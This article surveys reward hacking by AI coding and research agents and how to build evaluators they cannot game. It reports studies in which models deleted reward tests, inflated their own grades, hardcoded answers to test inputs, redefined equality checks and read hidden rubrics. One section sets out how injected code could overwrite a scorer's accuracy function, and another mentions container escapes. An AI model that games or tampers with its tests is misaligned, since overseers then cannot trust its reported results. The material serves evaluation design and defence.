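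Some people who read the transcripts objected to counting every edit to the reward function. The model's task was to report how many training episodes had taken place. It found a script that returned a reward of −10 for every answer, and a test to check that nobody had changed the script. In some transcripts, the model wrote that it wanted the maximum reward, and it deleted the test. In others, it seemed to think the script was faulty, or that the user would like to see progress, and it told the user about the edit. One reader judged only two of seven transcripts fully malign. Critics also found the scenario confusing because the script could not have been part of a working training system. A member of the research team replied that even well-intentioned edits were objectionable because the user had asked only for a number. The researcher agreed, however, that the paper should have described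 the range of motives.

The critics seem right that 45 overstates the number of deliberate attempts to gain reward. But the comparison with the helpful-only model still holds, because a broad definition would have counted that model's innocent edits too, and it made none. The training made the model more willing to edit the file, even if its reasons were often muddled. Anthropic found that training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, while its usual harmlessness training made no significant difference. The set-up was artificial, because the model had trained on tasks that rewarded dishonesty and knew it was in training.

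Africa and Ting's self-grading study, published in November 2025, has a cleaner comparison. Its two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised articles. Some runs used the model's own grade as its reward, while others kept the same prompts and self-grading but took the reward from an outside check.

On the summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. More than half of the 0.92 gap was ordinary overconfidence, and the other 0.37 or so came from control over the reward. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was about 0.20 with control and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral-7B inflated its arithmetic grades while reaching 0.75 accuracy, so a model that is getting better at its task may still be inflating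 its score.

Tampering with a test requires some code, unlike giving yourself a top grade. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A solution earned a small reward if it compiled and a much larger one if it passed every test. In one version of the training, the model couldn't tamper with the tests. In the other, its answer could redefine the function that ran them, although the prompt never suggested doing so.

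Wu and Tang then let all the trained models rewrite the tests on new problems. Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time if it had trained with write access and 2.5% if it had not. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. Write access during training also left the models worse at programming. When they could no longer edit the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems instead of 15.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9% instead of 6.8%.

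The models took about 25 training steps to find an exploit that worked. In the first ten or so steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the solution, and the solution failed them. The models went back to solving the problems for a while, then began to replace the tests with a line that only printed a message, which always passed. Wu and Tang saw this pattern with both models in all five repetitions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward by honest work and never returned to cheating, but the weaker Llama model did. This fits Africa and Ting's formula, in which the gain from tampering is larger when honest work earns less.

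The same study suggests that removing write access works better than leaving it in place and punishing its misuse. When Wu and Tang had another language model look for cheating and reduced the reward when it found any, cheating rates fell to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Their own method, a penalty based on patterns in the model's internal activations, lowered the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%. Training without write access led to far lower rates. They gave the models write access in order to study cheating, and they point out that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method.

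All of these trained models were small or are now old. Larger models tamper too, as o3 did in METR's tests. But designers can't predict how often a frontier model will tamper from the rates for small models in experiments set up to allow it.

### Locking the evaluator, the data or both

Atinafu and Cohen tested different locks in their credit-risk, image and sentiment folders. Each folder held training and evaluation scripts and a reference script that computed the metric. They looked for cheating by tampering with the evaluation or by leakage, which means reading the test data during training.

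Each task ran under four sets of rules. The first allowed everything. The second blocked leakage by denying the training script access to the test data. The third protected the evaluation by computing the score from untouched code stored outside the folder. The agent could still edit evaluate.py, and the software recorded any edit by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file. The fourth combined both protections.

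Atinafu and Cohen tested each set of rules with two language models. For each combination, they ran 120 scripted attacks, 120 runs in which the agent changed nothing, and 240 runs with ordinary agents. The results in the table were the same for both models.

| Rules | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything editable and readable | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
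| Evaluation protected | Never succeeded | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Test data protected | Always succeeded | Never succeeded | 50% |
| Both protected | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | 0% |

The 50% figure could reflect how one agent was built more than how often language models choose to tamper. The ordinary runs were split equally between two types of agent, "naive" and "instruction", and Atinafu and Cohen don't report the two types separately. If one type always edited the evaluation script and the other never did, the overall rate would be exactly 50%. This would also explain why the rate was the same for TinyLlama and the larger Qwen1.5. Thaman's 13 larger models had lower exploit rates, between 0% and 13.9%, even though Thaman counted every kind of exploit.

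The zeros are more useful, but they are partly guaranteed by the setup. When the evaluation was protected, the software replaced the reported metric with the trusted one, which an edit to evaluate.py could not affect. The zeros confirm that the defence works as intended against that edit, but they don't show whether a stronger agent would find another way to influence the trusted computation.

Ordinary agents never appeared to read the test data during training, but Atinafu and Cohen's log covered only the main process and could miss a file that the training script opened through another program. As the attacks show, a classifier that has memorised the test labels will score 0.99 even if the scorer is perfectly protected, and recomputing the score would only produce the same number.

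The runs in which the agent changed nothing served as a check for false accusations, and there were none. When everything was editable, the reported and trusted metrics disagreed in seven of 120 such runs with TinyLlama and four with Qwen, but Atinafu and Cohen classed these cases as inconclusive. A designer who compares two scores should likewise look for an edit or a forbidden read before concluding that the agent cheated.

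Protecting the evaluation increased the median running time of ordinary agents by 25% to 31%. With agents that changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that active agents trigger. A designer who needs a trusted score only at the end could probably avoid much of the added time by letting the agent use the ordinary script while it works.

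### Why a read-only file is not enough

The simplest protection is to make evaluate.py read-only, which prevents the agent from editing the file. But the script still has to load and run the classifier. If it does this within its own process, the classifier's code can usually change the scorer's memory, including the loaded copy of the script, which file permissions don't protect.

The agent could add a few lines to the classifier's code that run when evaluate.py loads it. Those lines could replace the function that computes accuracy with one that returns 0.99. They could also look up the correct labels in memory and return them as predictions, or print a result and stop the program before the real calculation starts. In each case, evaluate.py would be unchanged, so its fingerprint would still match. METR caught o3 using tricks like these, and *Who Grades the Agent?* mentions agents that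 passed the contradictory tests of a benchmark called ImpossibleBench by redefining when two values count as equal.

Running the classifier in a separate process protects the scorer's memory, but the two processes may still share files, installed software and permissions that the agent has changed. It is safer to assume that the agent controls everything in the environment where it worked, and to compute the score elsewhere.

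### Recompute the score from an untouched copy

A trusted score comes from an untouched copy of the scorer, run where the agent can't reach it. The designer can let the agent edit its own copy of evaluate.py freely, because those edits don't affect that score.

The designer then has to decide what to carry over from the agent's environment. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies the agent's code changes to a fresh container and then restores every test file to its original state, so altered settings, stored results and edited tests do not carry over. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to configure software for deployment, is stricter and collects only the kinds of file specified in advance for each task. It destroys the agent's environment, adds the collected files to an untouched copy of the project, restarts everything and runs hidden checks. An agent that started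 a service by hand gets no credit for it unless the submitted files can start the service again.

Submitted code can still share memory with the tests in a fresh container. In *BeyondSWE*, the submitted code runs in the same container as the restored tests and could interfere with them. The new environment may also have internet access. The graders of *FDE-Bench* had unrestricted access while building the submitted software, so an agent's files could in principle have contacted an outside server during the build.

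*Who Grades the Agent?* presents SplitBench, a framework that deals with this by having one program run each test and another judge the result. One of its tasks is to extend a small programming language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns `"ace"`. SplitBench copies the agent's changes onto a clean version of the project. A small program called an adapter then runs the expression in a sealed environment without network access and returns the result. A second program, outside that environment, holds the expected answer and compares it with the result.

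Even if the agent's code completely takes over the sealed environment and replaces the adapter, it can't pass by reporting that the tests succeeded, because the outside program checks only the returned value. To pass, the code has to return "ace", and the expected answer was never in the environment. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. The outside program also limits the size and format of what it accepts.

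The bank could use the same arrangement. It would copy the classifier into a sealed environment with the test applications but not their labels. The classifier would return one prediction for each application, and a script on the bank's own machine would compare the predictions with the labels and compute the accuracy. Even if the classifier's code tampered with everything in that environment, it could change only the predictions it returned, so it would reach 0.99 only by getting 99% of them right.

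The design is practical for many existing tests. Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task, and the new grader gave the same result as the original on 98.7% of attempts. Most of the remaining tasks needed more than a set of files, such as a running service, or required the code to reach a certain speed. An outside program can check a returned value against an answer, but it can't easily verify a speed reported from an environment the agent controls.

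The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written for the converted tasks, and SplitBench accepted none. That comparison is biased toward SplitBench, because a conversion entered the study only if it rejected its attacks. In a later trial, which is better evidence, agents attacked the finished tasks with full knowledge of the grading code but without the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts, and none of the others succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself.

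All of this relies on the environments staying isolated from each other. SplitBench assumes that containers and virtual machines work as configured, although *Who Grades the Agent?* acknowledges that agents have already escaped from containers and found new bugs in virtual machines. Everitt and colleagues expected this weakness in any defence based on isolation. Stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine for each test, makes an escape harder, and the designer can limit the damage by keeping the labels on a machine that never runs the agent's code.

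In most of the successful attacks on SplitBench, the attackers read the grading code, found that the original tests were too weak, and submitted work that passed them without completing the task. These attacks didn't require an escape.

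## Decide whether the agent may read the scoring code

Read access is harder to decide on than write access. The bank's agent has no legitimate reason to edit evaluate.py, but it could have good reason to read it, for example to learn whether approving a bad loan is penalized more than rejecting a good one. But reading the file would also show the agent how to score well without building a better classifier.

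### What an agent learns by reading

A scoring script often contains the exact cases it tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, uses the term "visible-test overfitting" for code that looks for particular test inputs, file names or expected strings and treats them specially. In one case, an agent working on the date library Carbon added a condition to its code because a visible test used a certain configuration. Such a patch can pass the test and fail in every other configuration. Gaming the score takes even less ingenuity if the agent can also read the correct labels. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) classified 1,107 rounds of work in which agents had exploited readable evaluation data. The agents copied the labels in 52.6% of the rounds and trained on them in 47.0%, and sometimes did both.

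The scoring code may also contain tolerances. One RE-Bench task, which BlueDot describes as particularly hackable, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model while keeping the final weights within a tolerance of the correct ones. An agent that knows the tolerance can skip as much computation as the tolerance allows. That is good engineering if the designer chose the tolerance because small differences don't matter, but a shortcut if the designer only wanted to allow for rounding errors and picked a generous number.

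The agent can also see which qualities the script doesn't measure. If evaluate.py computes only accuracy, the agent can tell that its score won't suffer if the classifier is slow or does badly on the few applicants under 25. The agent might still care about those things, but neither training nor selection on this score gives it a reason to.

Finally, reading the scorer may give the agent the idea of attacking it. This is the most speculative of the four effects. METR suggested it as an explanation for a large difference in o3's behaviour.

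### o3 on two sets of tasks

METR found that an early version of o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, occurring in roughly 30% of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests this made the function easier to bypass and primed the model to consider bypassing it. But METR offers two other explanations: RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results of its commands.

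Evidence is mixed on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman found higher exploit rates when honest solutions took more steps. But *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made coding tasks impossible to complete honestly and found that models cheated more on those that had originally been easier.

The scaffold a model runs in can affect how often it cheats. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in assignments ranging from protein design to chess. They ran each of six models in the software made for it and in a common scaffold. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate was 41.6% in its own software and 96.6% in the common scaffold, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed.

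METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating. On HCAST, a model that METR calls crude picked out suspicious runs for people to check, and it could have missed many others. So the factor of 43 doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer. To isolate it, an experiment would have to change only the agent's access to the scorer and keep the tasks, scaffolding and detection method the same.

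### An experiment that changes only the access

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) comes much closer. It starts with two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real projects), and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description.

In the "one-off" version of a task, one expected value in the tests is wrong. One problem, for example, asks for a function that counts certain integers. The right count for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second test requires a different result for the same input. The prompt tells the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes has violated the description. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that passed with the known correct fix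 or with no change at all. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

Cheating was common on the larger projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, but the agents had no tools there and just submitted code.

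Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Common, by editing tests or by writing code to fit them | High |
| Read only | Lower, mainly because edits to the tests no longer count | About as high |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Lower |

Hiding the tests removes an opportunity to cheat, which is valuable, but the near-zero pass rate on hidden tests is weak evidence of how the agent would behave if it found another opportunity. An agent can hardly write code to satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen, so the rate would be much the same however willing the agent was to cheat. Most of the few passes seem to have come from solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

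Hiding tests also makes honest work harder, because programmers use tests to find their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) estimates this effect with an experiment in which agents handled a series of requests in the same project. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The tests for each new feature stayed hidden throughout, so the estimate covers only the effect of hiding regression tests.

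Read-only access avoids that problem, but how much cheating it prevents depends on how the model cheats. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, so restoring the original tests worked well against Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including three that don't require editing the tests. They wrote special cases for the test inputs, redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or counted earlier calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input.

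Newer models seem to cheat mostly by adding special cases to their own code. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. The agents could edit the tests but were told not to. They cheated in 467 of 840 runs. They edited the test file in 27 of those runs and changed their own code to pass the faulty test in the other 440. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for instance, wrote a correct search function, then added a line that returned the wrong answer for the exact list in the test. Making the tests read-only would have blocked at most 6% of this cheating.

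Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined runs, and they reported the faulty test in 238. A designer who uses one of these Claude models would still be hasty to conclude that reading the tests is harmless, because *CheatBench* recorded cheating by Opus 5.5 in 62% of its mathematical research runs, where the temptation was an archive that supposedly contained another solver's proof.

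### Asking the agent not to cheat

Telling an agent not to abuse the tests it can see is the easiest precaution, but it had almost no effect on o3. METR took a RE-Bench task on which o3 often cheated, added different instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. When asked to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

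Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to their prompts, which otherwise left the expectation of honest work largely implicit. Most newer models respond better to the reminders. The figures are averages over ten kinds of task.

| Model | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
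| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |

Two words removed most of the problem for GPT-6 Astra but less than half of it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other reminder didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash at all.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested stricter prompts on 23 hacking challenges and found that their effect also varied within one family of models. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of the challenges with the ordinary prompt, 8.7% with a stricter one and none with the strictest. The stricter prompt didn't reduce Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 30.4%, but the strictest cut it to 4.3%. Opus 4.8 solved eight challenges without cheating under the ordinary prompt, 20 under the stricter one and 14 under the strictest. With only 23 challenges, the drop from 20 to 14 could partly be chance, but it's a good reason to measure performance as well as cheating when changing a prompt.

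The results for Opus 4.8 also depend heavily on the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used the same model as a baseline on 20 coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the reward-hacking problems users had reported. The hacking challenges suggest otherwise, as does Jain's finding that Opus 4.8 had looked up most of its successful SWE-bench Pro fixes.

Prompts help most when they resolve an ambiguity. In ImpossibleBench, the loosest prompt told the agent to implement the description and pass all the tests, but doing both was impossible. The strictest prompt told it to stop if it found a flawed test and explain the flaw. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest prompt. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5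 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

Ozer and Nti got an even clearer result by adding one sentence to their prompt. They had originally asked the agent for code that followed the description, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In the new sentence, they said that the description took priority over any test that contradicted it, that the agent should leave such a test failing, and that it could report the conflict. In 280 runs with this addition, none of the seven models cheated, including the five that had cheated in 88% of comparable runs.

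This supports Phan and colleagues' objection to impossible tasks in general, that an agent may not understand what the user wants when the task can't be done. In a chess experiment, they changed one sentence to ask about the agent's ability against other players instead of against the best chess programs. The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine it could reach from its environment fell from 90% to 15%. The rates in ImpossibleBench therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how often models cheat at work they can do. They are still informative, because real test suites contain mistakes and a designer won't know about all of them.

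### Giving the agent a way to report a broken test

An instruction to stop is more useful if the agent can stop without failing the task. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. This option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

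In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tried this with nine programming problems whose tests were defective by accident. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others contained wrong data. Gomez gave eight models a tool for reporting such defects, a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers, both, or neither. Each of these four combinations had 360 runs.

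With neither the tool nor the policy, the agents hacked the reward in 23.6% of runs. The tool alone reduced this to 15.0%, the policy alone to 9.7%, and the two together to 5.3%. A brief instruction in the prompt only reduced it to 16.9%. The agents solved about half of the problems with or without the tool and policy, so they weren't using reports to avoid difficult work. With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and all the remaining hacking came from two Gemini models.

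Gomez had selected models that already hacked fairly often, and nine problems are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But the reports are worth having even if the effect is smaller, because a designer who receives one can fix the test. If the agent quietly writes a special case instead, the test stays broken for the next agent.

### When the agent tries to read and fails

METR suggests that seeing the scorer primes a model to attack it. This is difficult to test because an agent that reads the code also learns how to attack it. Gerson and Aditya came across a case where an agent tried to read some code and learned nothing. In a two-week research project, they had models play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong computer opponent. The agent gained 10 points for a win and lost one for a defeat. It could buy hints, which was allowed, or tamper with the game.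 The agent could read the program that ran the game, but the researchers had compiled the opponent's code so that any attempt to inspect it produced an error.

o3 often tried anyway, and the runs in which it tried were also the ones in which it tended to cheat later. To see whether the attempt made a difference, Gerson and Aditya took four of o3's runs and went through them action by action. They restarted each run 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it, then compared how often o3 went on to cheat rather than buy a hint. Trying to inspect the opponent's code made cheating more likely, while starting the practice game instead made buying a hint more likely.

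o3 got only an error message when it tried to read the code, so the attempt can't have led to cheating by giving it useful information. o3 may have already begun to reason about getting the highest possible score, which led it both to try to read the code and to cheat. The experiment doesn't show whether the attempt itself had an effect apart from that reasoning. GPT-5 showed no such effect, and four runs of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

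Hiding the scoring code keeps an agent from learning what is in it, but the result suggests that this may not prevent cheating, because an agent that looks for the code may already be likely to cheat in some other way. Failed attempts to open the code are easy to log and could help reviewers decide which runs to read first, though with a model like GPT-5 they might not predict cheating.

### Disclose the specification and keep the scorer apart

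An agent needs to know what it should achieve, but usually not how its work will be checked. A specification describes the required behaviour, the limits and the relative importance of different goals. The scorer is one way of checking them, with its own test cases, shortcuts and gaps. Showing the agent the whole specification gives it a fair chance, even if it can't see the scorer.

The bank could tell its agent that the classifier has to work on next year's applications, that approving a bad loan is five times as costly as rejecting a good one, and that each decision may take at most 50 milliseconds. It could add a few hundred labelled applications and a script that checks the output format. The agent can use these to catch misunderstandings and ordinary bugs, which should recover some of the performance it would lose without any tests. The bank would keep the final test applications and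 the scoring code on another machine.

A tolerance or a time limit can go in the specification or be hidden from the agent. It is reasonable to show it to the agent if the designer would be satisfied with work that only just met it. The bank would be happy with a classifier that took 49 milliseconds, so the time limit belongs in the specification. It would not be happy if the agent skipped part of the training because the scorer ignored small errors, so it should tighten that tolerance and hide it from the agent until then.

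Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends a similar separation for AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a user-written evaluator scores each version. It advises users to "put scoring logic in a separate file invisible to the LLM". AlphaEvolve can still learn from the scores, so the page also recommends other checks. Users should reject programs that call functions for inspecting or altering their surroundings, run each program twice on the same input to see whether the results match, and be suspicious of any that finishes within microseconds, since its answer is probably hardcoded. They should also test the winning programs on held-out data. The page gives no measurements of how well any of this advice works.

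A scorer should count as separate only if the agent can't open it. One of the *CheatBench* tasks is a drawing competition whose prompt mentions a held-out rubric. The rubric was on the same machine as the agent, and the competition's settings and logs showed where it was. Claude Fable 5.1 read it in 90% of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 read it in every run, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never read it.

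Withholding the code doesn't fix a bad scorer. If evaluate.py ignores applicants under 25, an agent may neglect them whether or not it has read the script, and hiding the script keeps outsiders from seeing the gap and pointing it out. In economic models of disclosure, publishing a rule is the better choice under some conditions. But the experiments so far favour hiding the code that scores an agent's final work, provided that the specification is complete.

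### When hidden tests are unfair

Hidden tests are fair only if a competent reader could work out from the specification what they enforce, and often that isn't possible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI selected these tasks based on o3's failures, 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of its 500 tasks.

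In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that weren't in the description. One task asked for a diagram tool to recognise type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

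OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, it audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some were broken because hidden tests enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt.

Tests like these lower everyone's score, and they also favour agents that have information about the test over agents that do what the description says. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 cited a later release of the software that had introduced this parameter, and it predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. If developers train on such tasks, they reward a model for guessing what the grader checks, which is one of the habits that hiding the tests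 should discourage.

A designer can look for unfair tests before using them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes model-based judges that checked whether hidden tests relied on unsupported assumptions. When every attempt at a task failed, other judges considered whether the task was difficult or its requirements were incomplete. Gomez's study suggests another method. To find which solutions were correct despite the defective tests, Gomez had two models from different companies write their own checking rules from the problem statement alone. The two models had no genuine disagreements in 424 disputed runs. If two independent readers of a specification can't derive what a hidden test requires, the designer should add the requirement to the specification or remove it from the test. In the diagram task, the description could have given the function's name, or the tests could have checked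 the diagram instead.

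## Economic models of when publishing a rule helps

Universities, lenders and employers had to decide whether to publish their selection rules long before anyone had to decide whether a coding agent may read its tests. Applicants who know the rule can adapt to it, sometimes without becoming any better qualified. In several mathematical models, the organisation still gets better results by publishing the rule. These findings depend on assumptions about what applicants can change and how hard those changes are, and these assumptions often don't hold for AI agents.

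### A bar that allows for gaming

The standard model of this problem comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which shares its name. A decision-maker publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person can then change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), which both sides know. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Someone the rule would reject will therefore change their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The decision-maker wants to judge people by their original features, because the changes don't affect whether they should be accepted. In one example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well, so it considers the number of books in admissions. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody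 reads.

A decision-maker who can predict how people will respond to a published rule can allow for that response when setting it. Suppose an exam should pass everyone whose true score is 60 or more, but any candidate can inflate their score by up to 10 points, and a pass is worth that effort. If the published bar is 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will pass. Raising the bar to 70 fixes this, because candidates with a true score of at least 60 can still reach it, and those below 60 can't and so don't try.

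The examiner has to know how many points candidates can add through show. A bar of 70 would pass people with a true score of 55 if candidates could add 15 points, and it would fail qualified candidates with scores from 60 to 64 if they could add only 5. Hardt and colleagues used review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test how much such mistakes matter. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for example by removing a link to malware. Their rule classified spam better than a standard method, even when the estimates had large errors and spammers gamed the rule only a little.

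The best rule may also be hard to compute. The problem is manageable when the cost of a change depends only on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. Without that restriction on costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

### The price of opacity

The examiner could instead keep the bar of 70 secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results. An agent that sends 128 submissions to a grading service is inferring the rule in much the same way. Candidates who don't know the bar will guess, and the table shows how the qualified ones fare if everyone makes the same guess.

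| Candidates believe the bar is | What they do | Qualified candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70, because the examiner published it | Those from 60 to 69 raise their scores to 70 | None |
| 69 | Those from 59 to 68 stop at 69 | Everyone from 60 to 69 |
| 74 | Those from 60 to 63 think it is out of reach and don't try | Everyone from 60 to 63 |

Candidates do only as much as they think they need to, so a guess one point too low does more damage than a guess four points too high. Real candidates would probably add a few points for safety, which would prevent some of these failures but waste more effort.

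Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the increase in errors when the decision-maker keeps such a rule secret. Write f for the rule, g for people's guess at it, and err(f, g) for the share of people whom f misjudges when they respond to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f).

Let E be the share of people who get a different result because the rule is secret. The price is certain to be positive if

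E > 2 × err(f, f).

Each person in group E gets the right result under one policy and the wrong result under the other. Hiding the rule can correct at most a share err(f, f) of the results, since only that share was wrong under the published rule. If E contains more than twice that share of people, hiding the rule must create more errors than it corrects. For example, if a published rule misjudges 5% of people, hiding it will increase errors whenever it changes more than 10% of the results. In the exam, the published bar makes no errors, so any change in the results increases errors.

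The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the examiner sets the bar at 68 by mistake. If the bar is public, candidates with true scores of 58 and 59 wrongly pass. If it is secret and everybody guesses 70, those candidates give up and fail, while everyone with 60 or more still passes. Here, as in the table, secrecy changes results only from pass to fail, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model. Secrecy therefore helps only if most of the people it excludes are unqualified.

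They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, using the platform's risk ratings as the correct answers. The simulated applicants learned about the secret rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. Because the model determined how the applicants behaved, the simulation shows how large the effect could be if people respond as the theory assumes, but doesn't test whether they do.

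The comparison also assumes the decision-maker uses the same raised bar in both cases. An examiner who hid the bar could set it at 60 instead. If no candidate added any show, that would pass the right people and spare them the extra effort. But if candidates added points just in case, some with true scores in the fifties would pass. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker who knew how people would guess at the rule could learn a good one while keeping it secret. But hiding a rule usually makes people's responses harder to predict.

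### Rules that change over time

Secrecy can do more damage while the decision-maker is still learning what the rule should be. In online classification, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker can revise the rule after each one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, much as students rely on last year's admission cut-offs. Each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

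Compared with showing people the current rule, this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is roughly the largest number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same one. Both results assume that an opponent chooses who arrives and that some available rule would have judged everyone correctly. A decision-maker who used that rule from the start would make no mistakes even if it were secret, so the extra mistakes come from changing a rule that people can't see. The bank could have a similar problem if it revised evaluate.py every week and used an agent whose habits came from training on earlier versions.

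A decision-maker who picks rules at random can still benefit from showing people the rule that was picked. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) let the decision-maker draw a rule at random for each person, while an opponent chooses who comes next. If people know only the probabilities of the rules, the number of extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can grow in proportion to the number of people. If each person sees the drawn rule before responding, and the opponent has fixed the order of people in advance, the number of extra mistakes can grow as slowly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of people. Leaving aside a factor for the number of possible rules, that is about 100 extra mistakes for 1,000 people and 10,000 for a million, so the rate falls from 10% to 1%. Randomness protects the decision-maker from the opponent, and showing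 the drawn rule makes each person's response easier to handle.

All these results depend on how people guess. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) points out that no single model of people with partial information has become standard.

### Publishing a rule to encourage real improvement

In the models so far, changing your features never makes you better qualified. This assumption fits opening extra credit cards to raise a credit score, but not studying harder for an exam. If a rule measures something people can really improve, publishing it may lead them to improve it.

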